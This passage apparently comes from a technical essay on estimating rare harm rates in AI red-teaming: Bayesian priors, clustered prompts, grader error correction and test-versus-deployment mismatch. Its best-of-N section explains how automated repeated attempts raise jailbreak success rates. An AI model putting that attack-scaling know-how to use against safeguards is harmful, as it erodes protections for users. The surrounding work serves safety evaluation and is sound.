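They also make what they call an ad hoc change to the interval for one failure, moving its lower limit from 0.5% to zero in a 20-trial test. A model with a true rate just below 0.5% would produce at least one failure in about 10% of tests, and without this change, the interval from every one of those tests would start above the true rate. They make the mirror-image changes for tests in which all or all but one of the trials fail, and they leave the other limits alone.

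The same repair raises the one-sided bound for a clean test from 1.92/n to 3.0/n. Coverage would still be only 90% for true harm rates just above the one-failure bound, and 91% for rates just above the two-failure bound. Because the repair in effect drops the prior for the one result where it worked badly, the new bound is no longer a 95% credible bound. The Jeffreys posterior puts 98.6% of its probability below it.

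Thulin's minimum coverage of about 88% for 250 trials has the same cause. At that sample size, the two-sided Jeffreys interval for zero failures ends at about 1.00%, and the interval for six failures starts at about 1.01%. If the true rate lies between these limits, about 8% of tests have no failures and another 4% have six or more, and the intervals from all of these tests miss the true rate. The two-sided minimum is a little higher than the one-sided 85% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of the posterior probability above its upper limit, so that limit is higher.

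### Why good average coverage offers little comfort

The main defence of the Jeffreys interval is that its coverage is close to 95% on average over all true rates. Thulin summarizes the argument for judging intervals by average coverage, which is that coverage is usually lowest near 0% or 100%, where it may be of no practical interest, and that many widely used methods, including the bootstrap, reach their stated level only on average. This defence is reasonable for a poll or a clinical trial with a success rate near 50%, but a red team testing a model for rare harms is working near 0%, where coverage is worst.

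If true rates follow the Jeffreys prior, the average coverage of the one-sided bound is exactly 95%, for the same reason that the uniform prior did so well in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation. But the prior assigns only 6.4% probability to rates below 1%, and 2.0% to rates below 0.1%. In a test of 300 trials, the lowest range of true rates with coverage below 95% runs from about 0.64% to 0.99%. That range has 1.2% of the weight in an average over the Jeffreys prior and 0.35% in an average over a uniform one, so a serious shortfall there barely lowers either average.

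Garthwaite and colleagues point out that true rates below the bound for a clean test also inflate the average. Coverage at these rates is 100%, because every possible result gives a bound above the true rate. When they leave this range out, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys bound has an average coverage of 94.1% with 8 trials, 94.6% with 20 and 94.8% with 50. They call the method "consistently liberal", meaning that its coverage is too low. With 20 trials, the exact method averages 97.1% and the mid-P method 95.4%.

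They propose a stricter standard than the overall average. A method is "locally correct" if its average coverage between each pair of neighbouring drops in coverage is at least the stated level. They prove that the mid-P method meets this standard at the usual confidence levels for samples of up to 200. The Jeffreys method does not meet it, because its average coverage in a large test is about 93.6% between its bounds for zero and one failure.

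These shortfalls are much smaller than the Wald interval's, and they don't affect very safe models, because the Jeffreys bound is always high enough when the true rate is well below 1.92/n. The bound can be too low for models that are somewhat too dangerous to release, which are the ones a release test has to catch.

### Predicting the next failure

The disagreement between priors becomes easier to see if the evaluator predicts future results instead of estimating a rate. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − θ)ᵐ over the posterior. With a uniform prior this is

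(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

and with the Jeffreys prior it is approximately

√((n + ¼)/(n + m + ¼))

After 20 trials with no failures, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 trials is 98% under the uniform prior, 86% under the Jeffreys prior, and 73% under Kerman's Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior. Over the next 20 trials, the chance is 49% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior.

The rule of three can't predict how many failures a second test will have. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticizes using it to call 3 a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future experiment. The rule limits the expected number of events, and the actual number varies around that. If the true rate were 3/n, a second test of n trials would have more than three failures about 35% of the time. A Bayesian prediction accounts for both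 this variation and the uncertainty about the rate. After a clean first test, the uniform prior gives a 6.25% chance of four or more failures in a second test of the same large size, so 3 falls slightly short of a 95% limit. The Jeffreys prior gives a chance of about 2.2%.

### Which prior to use instead

Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior among the usual defaults. They show that the exact bound is the only popular non-Bayesian method that leads to the rule of three. Among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. The Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, so it adds to the evidence for a very low rate when the data already point that way.

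The uniform prior also suits an evaluator who wants an upper bound. For any number of failures, its bound equals the exact method's bound for the same number of failures in one more trial. With 20 trials, coverage just above the zero-failure bound is 94.2%, and the shortfall from 95% shrinks as the number of trials grows. In a release decision, the uniform prior therefore gives almost the same protection as the exact method, and it also produces a full posterior that the evaluator can use for predictions.

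The uniform prior's lower bounds, however, are poor. A regulator who wants to show that a model's harm rate is at least some value might use a one-sided 95% lower bound. After one failure in a large test of n trials, the uniform prior puts this bound at 0.355/n. If the model's true rate is just below that, 30% of tests have at least one failure and so give a lower bound that is too high, which leaves coverage at 70%. The Jeffreys prior has coverage of about 84% in the corresponding case. Because the uniform prior errs towards higher rates, it is cautious for judging whether a model is safe enough, but not for proving that a model is dangerous.

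The dispute extended to outcomes with more than two categories, as when a red team sorts its trials into no harm, fraud, self-harm and so on. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) argues that an "overall objective" prior others had proposed for such data is inadequate when some categories have no events. Tuyl again recommends a uniform prior, and notes that Jeffreys himself had proposed one for this model.

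Winkler and colleagues reject all of these defaults for tests without events. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. With symmetric Beta(a, a) priors, the bound rises from almost zero when a is tiny to 1.8% when a is 1. They conclude that an analysis can't be objective if its result depends so strongly on the choice of default. Every symmetric prior also gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no doctor would believe.

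They suggest using what is known about the old agent. In their example, the evaluator expects a reaction rate of 0.15% before seeing any results and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these judgements and carries about as much information as 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. If the prior mean stays at 0.15% and its weight varies from one patient to 5,000, the bound is at most 0.4%.

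This uses more evidence, but the answer then depends heavily on a judgement that no one can check from the clean trials. After 20 clean trials, a red team using the same prior would calculate a 12% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000, compared with 86% under the Jeffreys prior. A prior based on an earlier model is reasonable if the new model resembles it, but a new model may have new abilities and new ways to fail. The developer, who has an interest in a low estimate, may also be the one choosing the prior. A developer who relies on an informative prior should at least publish that prior alongside the result under a default one, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the test.

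*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) describes a method in which an expert only has to judge whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible, rather than describe a complete prior. A red team can apply a similar idea by finding the prior at which its decision would change. Suppose a developer will release a model if its estimated harm rate is below 1%, and the team has seen no failures in 20 trials. With a Beta(a, 1) prior, the posterior mean is a/(a + 21), which is below 1% only if a is less than 0.21. The team can then discuss whether anyone has good grounds for a prior that favours low rates so strongly.

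Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious bound can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Combined with a prevalence of one in 250,000, that bound gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder. With a prior based on expert advice, the expected false-positive rate was 0.007% and the chance of the disorder was 5.3%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate and so made the disorder seem about a third as likely as it did with the expert prior. Similarly, if a developer compares an upper bound on an old model's harm rate with a best estimate of a new model's, the improvement will look larger than it probably is.

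### How much a clean result can prove

An evaluator can avoid a prior over all possible rates by comparing just two of them. Kaur takes one rate, p₁, to represent elevated risk and a lower one, p₀, to represent acceptable risk. The evidence from n clean trials is the ratio of the probabilities of that result under the two rates:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model has the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. With p₁ = 1%, p₀ = 0.5% and 20 clean trials, Λ is 0.90. An evaluator who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 47.5%, so the trials barely distinguish between them.

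Kaur also calculates the probability of what she calls false certification, the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a clean test. To keep it below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 trials if the rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These figures come from solving the exact bound for n, and are roughly three divided by the rate. The next table compares them with the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

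| What the clean test should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A model with a clean test can have more than a 5% chance of being unsafe even when the false-certification probability is below 5%. With 299 trials, a model that fails 1% of the time has a clean test 5% of the time, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has a clean test only 22% of the time. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, a clean test still leaves an 18% chance that the model has the higher rate.

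To decide how much evidence is enough, Kaur compares how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The developer should then release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the evidence must lower the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at an elevated rate of 1%. The result also depends on the starting odds, so evaluators still have to agree on a prior, though in a simpler form. An evaluator who began with odds of 1 to 10 would need only a factor of 10.

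Existing benchmarks are large enough to be useful for common harms. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model produces no failures on them, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of nearly 14. A clean run is much weaker evidence about lower rates. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a clean run 59% of the time. When the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a single failure would nearly double them.

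Kaur emphasizes that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. But above an elevated rate of about 0.27%, both results suggest the model is safer. With a 1% rate, for example, we would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly 7.

Some harms are too rare for any practical test of this kind. With 100,000 independent trials, seeing no failures can halve the odds that the model has the elevated harm rate only if that rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If the rate were one in 100,000, the test would show no failures 37% of the time. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

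All of these sample sizes depend on rates the evaluator assumes. The 458 trials needed for a factor of 10 at a 1% rate become 230 if the acceptable rate is zero, and about 2,280 if it is 0.9%. The scoring rule also matters. A stricter judge that counts borderline outputs as harmful raises the rates and reduces the number of trials needed, but the test then measures a broader kind of harm. Kaur says that published harm rates for leading models are sparse, and describes the values she uses as "defensible rather than authoritative". The exact upper bound doesn't depend on any assumed rate, and is 0.57% for a clean run of AdvBench.

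## Repeated prompts, related prompts and grading errors

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that trials are independent and that the evaluator knows which outputs are harmful. Both assumptions can fail even if the prompts are a fair sample of deployment. Test writers often build hundreds of prompts from a few templates, and evaluators run the same prompt several times, so trials may not be independent. The grader that labels the outputs, usually another AI model, also makes mistakes.

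### Prompts that fail together

Suppose a red team takes 20 requests and writes 25 versions of each. If one version gets a harmful output, the other versions of that request are more likely to get one too, because they ask for the same thing. The share of harmful outputs still equals the harm rate on average, but it varies more from test to test than the binomial formula implies, so binomial intervals are too narrow.

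The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. After one prompt fails, the chance that another prompt in its family also fails is θ + ρ(1 − θ). With a harm rate θ of 1% and a ρ of only 0.1, that chance is 10.9%, almost eleven times the harm rate.

The effect on the count k follows from adding up variances. Each of the n trials contributes θ(1 − θ). Each trial also has m − 1 relatives in a family of size m, and each of these pairings adds ρθ(1 − θ). The total is

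variance of k = nθ(1 − θ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate with the same precision. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. The red team's 500 prompts would then be equivalent to about 147 independent ones.

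Putting this number, 147.06, into the Beta posterior by dividing both the harmful and the harmless counts by 3.4 gives only a rough approximation. The formula accepts fractions, but the update rule comes from the binomial probability of k failures in n independent trials, where n must be a whole number. The exact interval has the same problem, so Kaur recommends computing it from the original counts and reporting a second interval from a model of the correlation.

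The design effect also corrects only the variance, but interpreting a clean test requires the probability of seeing no failures. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass 500 independent trials 0.7% of the time and 147 independent trials 23% of the time. If each family has its own harm rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, the model would pass 8% of the time. If the model instead fails 10.9% of the time on some families and never on the rest, ρ is still 0.1, but it would pass 16% of the time.

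The next table gives 95% upper bounds after a clean test of 20 families with 25 prompts each. The last column assumes that family rates follow a Beta distribution.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from Beta-distributed family rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

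The shortcut is too cautious here for intermediate correlations, but ignoring the correlation is worse. In the last row, all 25 versions of a request have the same result, so the red team has effectively run 20 trials. The evaluator can't tell from a clean test which row applies, because the results are the same whatever ρ is. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from an earlier model or a similar test, or publish bounds for several values of ρ.

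### A separate rate for each family

A hierarchical model gives each family its own harm rate and estimates how much these rates vary. Bowyer and colleagues use one for benchmarks with several questions about the same passage of text. In their model, the rate for family t is a draw from

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The beta distribution of the family rates θₜ has mean θ, the overall rate, and the number d controls its spread. When d is large, all families have nearly the same rate and the trials are close to independent. The correlation between two trials in the same family is ρ = 1/(d + 1). Given θ and d, the number of failures in a family follows the beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial averaged over the possible values of θₜ.

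To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of θ and d from their priors and calculate the probability of the observed counts under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled θ values is the credible interval, which accounts for the uncertainty about d.

They tested the hierarchical model on simulated clustered data against alternatives including the Wald, bootstrap, Wilson and exact intervals, a Bayesian interval that ignored the clusters, and a Wald interval with clustered standard errors. This common adjustment adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. The Wald interval with clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small samples. After a test with no harmful responses, the clustered standard error is zero, as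 is the ordinary one.

As in the simpler simulation, the hierarchical model had the advantage of using the same priors that generated the data. The prior for d, Gamma(1, 1), also assumes very strong clustering. It gives ρ a median of 0.59 and only about a one in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. The simulation is good evidence that ignoring clusters is dangerous when correlation is high, but a red team with weakly related prompts should choose a different prior for d. It could also replace the uniform prior for θ with Beta(1/2, 1/2), though this would not be the exact Jeffreys prior, because Jeffreys's rule depends on the whole statistical model.

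### Several responses to one prompt

Repeated samples from the same prompt also form a cluster. In its 2023 test of Claude 2, for example, Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt. The prompts included some common jailbreaks from the internet, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*.

The rate per prompt was 4 in 328, or 1.2%. The rate per response is unpublished, but if one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or between 0.24% and 1.22% of the 1,640 total. Dividing the four prompts by the number of responses would mix the units and give the lowest possible figure. Kaur notes that, for one of the four prompts, the model card describes a failure in about half of the sampled responses. That prompt's responses were evidently far more likely to be harmful than a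 typical prompt's, which is an example of correlation within a cluster.

More samples per prompt can't replace more prompts. With K prompts and m responses to each, the effective sample size is Km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which approaches K/ρ as m grows. If ρ were 0.5, Anthropic's 1,640 responses to 328 prompts would be equivalent to 547 independent ones, and even unlimited responses to those prompts would be equivalent to only 656.

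### From one attempt to a thousand

The share of prompts with at least one harmful response rises with the number of attempts per prompt. This matters when an attacker can automate the attempts and needs only one to work. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the attack success rate after N attempts per prompt from far fewer attempts.

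They assume that each prompt has a fixed probability of producing harm on one attempt, and that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across prompts. A prompt with probability θ survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of prompts that have not yet produced harm:

1 − ASR(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

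Here ASR(N) is the attack success rate after N attempts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α). The exponent α depends on how many prompts have success probabilities close to zero. The surviving share falls faster when α is larger, although one passage in the paper incorrectly gives the opposite relationship.

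Feng and colleagues run a simulation with α = 0.4 and β = 4, so attempts succeed 9.1% of the time on average. The formula gives at least one success on 41% of prompts after 10 attempts per prompt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. If every prompt had the same 9.1% rate, 10 attempts would succeed on 61% of prompts and 100 attempts on almost all of them. Variation between prompts slows the rise because attempts succeed early on the easy prompts, leaving the resistant ones.

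The same variation affects the estimated per-attempt rate for GPT-6 Astra in Gray Swan's test, where at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios. The earlier estimate of 0.6% per attempt assumed that all scenarios were equally vulnerable. If scenarios differ but the attempts within each one are independent, the average rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. It would be 8.5% if every attempt succeeded in the vulnerable scenarios and none succeeded elsewhere.

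Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They combined three automated attackers, two target models and two AI graders, which made twelve settings. In each setting they fitted the Beta distribution to the results of 100 attempts per request, predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with the measured rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. This figure appears in the abstract and matches the average of the twelve errors in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

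A simpler method, which uses each prompt's observed share of successes as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points. It is inaccurate for prompts with no successes in 100 attempts because it sets their probability of success to zero. The Beta model gives them a small probability of success, which matters over 1,000 attempts.

These predictions are good, but they relied on 15,900 trials per setting, 100 for each of 159 requests. The largest error was 6.05 points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% and a measured rate of 88.6%. The predictions also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where 100 attempts provide little information. A Beta distribution implies that every prompt eventually fails, so the formula will predict too high a rate if some prompts never do.

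The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), describes uncertainty about one unknown rate before testing, and the posterior narrows as trials accumulate. The fitted distribution is also a Beta, but it describes how much the rates differ between prompts, so it settles on their actual spread and stays wide if they differ a lot. Feng and colleagues say that the fitted values are specific to the chosen set of requests, attacker, target and grader. An evaluator who used them as a default prior for another model's harm rate would be assuming that the new rate resembled that of a random HarmBench request.

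### How a grader's errors change the rate

Feng and colleagues measured success with AI graders, so they predicted how often a grader would flag an output as harmful. Over many attempts, even rare grading errors add up. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, 63% of completely safe prompts will get at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts.

AI grading is now routine. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes how another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated Claude Sonnet 5.5 sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If Sonnet 5.5 never misled anyone, a 1% false-positive rate for one of these behaviours would still produce about 41 false alarms.

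Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A fraction θ of outputs is harmful and 1 − θ is harmless, so the expected share of flagged outputs is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches all harmful outputs but has a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 trials, the grader flags 100 harmful outputs and about 999 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and ten of every eleven flags are wrong. The Jeffreys interval for this count runs from about 1.03% to 1.16%. More trials would narrow the interval around 1.1% without moving it toward the true rate.

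False positives raise the observed rate and missed harms lower it. The two errors cancel when the true harm rate θ equals f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the false-positive rate and s is the grader's sensitivity. With f = 1% and s = 90%, they cancel at a harm rate of 9.1%, and the grader overstates every rate below that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any grader with some false positives overstates the harm rate when the true rate is low enough.

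Solving the equation for θ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to failure rates:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

In the example, (1.099% − 1%)/(100% − 1%) recovers the true 0.1%. The correction works well when f and s are known, but evaluators have to estimate them from outputs that people have also labelled. With c₀ labelled harmless outputs and c₁ labelled harmful ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

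[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/c₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/c₁] / (s − f)²

They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled ones. Intervals based on the raw flags almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. Intervals based on this variance, with small-sample adjustments, had close to 95% coverage. However, the simulated rates were five percentage points apart, so except for zero they included none of the very low rates that matter most in safety testing.

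At such rates the uncertainty about f dominates, and increasing n does not reduce it. To estimate a 0.1% harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points when f is 1%, an evaluator would need about 39,000 human-labelled harmless outputs. Having people label 39,000 random test outputs instead would give a direct estimate of the harm rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected AI grader beats human labels alone. If the grader is right about 99% of both harmful and harmless outputs, it can beat them only when the true harm rate is between about 1% and 99%, even with unlimited graded outputs. At 90% accuracy, the range shrinks to between 17% and 83%.

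For rare harms, having people check only the flagged outputs usually takes much less work. In the example, they would review about 1,100 outputs and find the 100 harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI graders, uses a related correction that multiplies the attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on the harm rate, so evaluators can't reuse one model's figure for another. The grader in the example has a precision of 9% on a model with a 0.1% harm rate, but would have 92% on a model with a 10% harm rate.

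Reviewing the flags doesn't find harms that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that handle transactions, where the grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In the study's main batch, the grader flagged nothing, which left no flags for the standard correction to adjust. If the grader's sensitivity is unknown, a flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate. If the grader is known to catch 20% of harmful outputs, 300 trials without a flag give an upper bound of about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader. According to the study, its one-in-five figure counts failure patterns, while the correction requires the share of individual harmful conversation turns that the grader catches. The Claude 2 result has the same mismatch of units.

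### When the grader's error rates change

The correction assumes that s and f are the same in the labelled outputs and the test. The harm rate can differ between them, so an evaluator can collect extra harmful examples to measure sensitivity. Some other methods start from the harm rate in the labelled sample and adjust it for the difference between the shares flagged in the sample and the test. These methods can have lower variance, but Lee and colleagues show that they are biased when the two harm rates differ.

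A grader's error rate is hard to keep constant in red teaming, because the style of the outputs varies with the attack and the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety graders with human labels on outputs from four open-weight models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the graders were close to chance on average. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

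The audit probably makes the graders look worse than they would on a full test set, because people labelled only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out most of the clear refusals. The results are still troubling for red teams, since the attack success rate counts flagged outputs as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the grader's precision. That attack makes very many attempts per prompt, which gives the grader more chances to make a mistake.

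When a grader performs close to chance, the correction is inaccurate and useless because its denominator, s − f, is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can become much wider in this case. For example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

The definition of harm also affects s and f. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partially successful attacks as successes, so by its standard a grader that flags only complete answers would miss some successes. The study also runs its graders on a model without safety training, because an ordinary model may refuse to process harmful text, causing errors unrelated to the grading rule.

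An evaluator can account for both clustering and grader error in one interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. A red team could do the same, resampling whole prompt families instead of papers. The study's grader wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the exact 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. That interval may be narrow enough for estimating the rate of a common event, but it would be far too wide for estimating a harm rate of 0.1%.

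Resampling also fails after a test with no flags, because no resample can contain a flag. A hierarchical model can still give an interval if it treats the grader's error rates as unknowns and estimates them from human-labelled outputs. The Jeffreys prior is a reasonable starting point for each error rate, since people can label a random sample of outputs and count the grader's mistakes.

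## What happens when test prompts differ from deployment

Suppose a red team has none of the problems in the previous section. Its trials are independent, its grader is perfect, and it chooses its source of prompts, Q, before seeing any results. The Jeffreys interval can then be calibrated for the test rate, θ(Q). But the developer wants to know the deployment rate, θ(D), and the calculation doesn't use D. How often the interval contains θ(D) depends on the gap between the two rates, and can range from always to almost never.

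### An estimate that is far too high

Suppose that 1% of a model's traffic consists of hazardous requests, such as jailbreak attempts, and that 5% of these lead to harm. The other 99% is ordinary traffic, with a harm rate of 0.01%. The deployment rate is

θ(D) = 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%

A red team draws 100 prompts at random from only the hazardous requests, so θ(Q) is 5%. In a typical test, five of the outputs are harmful. The Jeffreys posterior has a mean of 5.4% and a 95% interval from 1.9% to 10.6%.

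This is a good estimate of the test rate. The interval contains 5% whenever the count is between two and nine, which gives a coverage of 93.5%. The same intervals rarely contain the deployment rate of 0.06%. Even one harmful output gives an interval that starts at 0.11%, so the interval contains 0.06% only if all 100 trials are harmless, which happens in 0.6% of tests. A developer who used the posterior mean as a forecast would expect about 54,000 harmful outputs in a million interactions, when the true expected number is about 600.

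The red team's work is still useful. Hazardous requests cause 83% of the harm in this example, so a developer who knew that they made up 1% of traffic could multiply the 5% harm rate by 1% and get close to the overall harm rate. But the 1% has to come from traffic data, because the testers chose what share of their prompts would be hazardous.

### A bound that gets worse with more testing

Testers can also overlook a whole category of requests, perhaps those in a language none of them speaks. Suppose this category makes up 0.5% of traffic and 20% of its requests lead to harm. It then adds 0.1 percentage points to the deployment harm rate. If the rest of the traffic has a harm rate of 0.01%, the deployment rate is about 0.11%. The team draws its test prompts at random from the rest, so the test rate is 0.01%.

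A test of 100 trials will almost certainly be clean, which gives a one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper bound of 1.9%. This is well above the true rate, but only because 100 trials are too few to give a smaller bound. With 10,000 trials, the team has a 37% chance of a clean test, which would give a bound of 0.019%, less than a fifth of the true rate.

| Trials | Jeffreys bound after a clean test | Coverage of the test rate (0.01%) | Coverage of the deployment rate (0.11%) |
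|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.096% | 100% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.038% | 100% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.019% | 100% | 0.06% |

Someone who looked only at the test rate would not notice the problem, because the bound is above that rate every time and gets closer to it with more trials. The exact method only delays the failure. After a clean test, its bound falls below the deployment rate at about 2,700 trials, compared with about 1,750 for the Jeffreys bound.

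### Meng's result on large samples

Survey researchers have the same problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. For a population of N people, of whom n answer,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is n/N, the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ to about 1/√N. When people select themselves, nothing forces ρ to be that small, and the sample is worth about as much as a random one of size

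f/((1 − f)ρ²)

The number of people who answered matters only through f, their share of the population.

Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. In an even race, if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered, ρ would be about −0.005, close to what Meng estimates from a large election survey. The 2.3 million answers would then be about as informative as a random sample of 400. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, while the usual formula gives 0.06 percentage points.

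Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) includes a comment that the paradox is entirely due to error bars that count only sampling error instead of total error. The study that criticized two very large US surveys on COVID-19 vaccination found that they had narrower error bars and more bias than a smaller traditional poll. In a 2021 Harvard article, Meng says such a survey can be worse than none, since without one researchers at least know that they don't have the answer.

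A red team has no fixed population of prompts, but similar algebra works for distributions. If every input in Q also occurs in deployment, then

θ(Q) − θ(D) = Cov[Q(x)/D(x), h(x)]

with the covariance taken over deployment inputs. The ratio Q(x)/D(x) measures how heavily the testers oversample an input. The test rate is too high if they mostly oversample inputs that lead to harm, and too low if they mostly oversample harmless ones. The number of trials doesn't appear, so more trials shrink the interval but leave the gap as it was.

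When test prompts differ from deployment inputs, a small sample is less likely to produce an interval that misses the deployment rate. Suppose that 5% of test prompts and 4% of deployment inputs lead to harm. By Meng's normal approximation, a 95% interval for the test rate contains the deployment rate 93% of the time with 100 trials, 71% with 1,000 and 0.5% with 10,000. With 100 trials, the gap between the two rates is only half a standard error, so it hardly affects coverage. Once the gap exceeds five standard errors, coverage is practically zero. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies passively collected machine-learning data, likewise concludes that adding data is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling.

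ρ can't be estimated from the sample alone, as both Meng and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) point out, because the sample has no data on people who didn't take part. Pollsters can calculate ρ once they learn the election result, but a red team has no comparable result before release. The formula also covers only sampling errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination study, objects that the formula ignores other errors in surveys. In red teaming, the grader's mistakes would be a source of error in addition to the mismatch between Q and D.

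### When tests are harder than use

An upper bound on the test rate can still be valid for deployment when Q and D differ. Suppose the evaluator has good reason to believe that the test rate θ(Q) is at least as large as the deployment rate θ(D). Any number above the test rate is then also above the deployment rate, so an upper bound with 95% coverage for the test rate has at least 95% coverage for the deployment rate. In the example with hazardous requests, the upper limit of 10.6% is correct, although it is 177 times the true rate.

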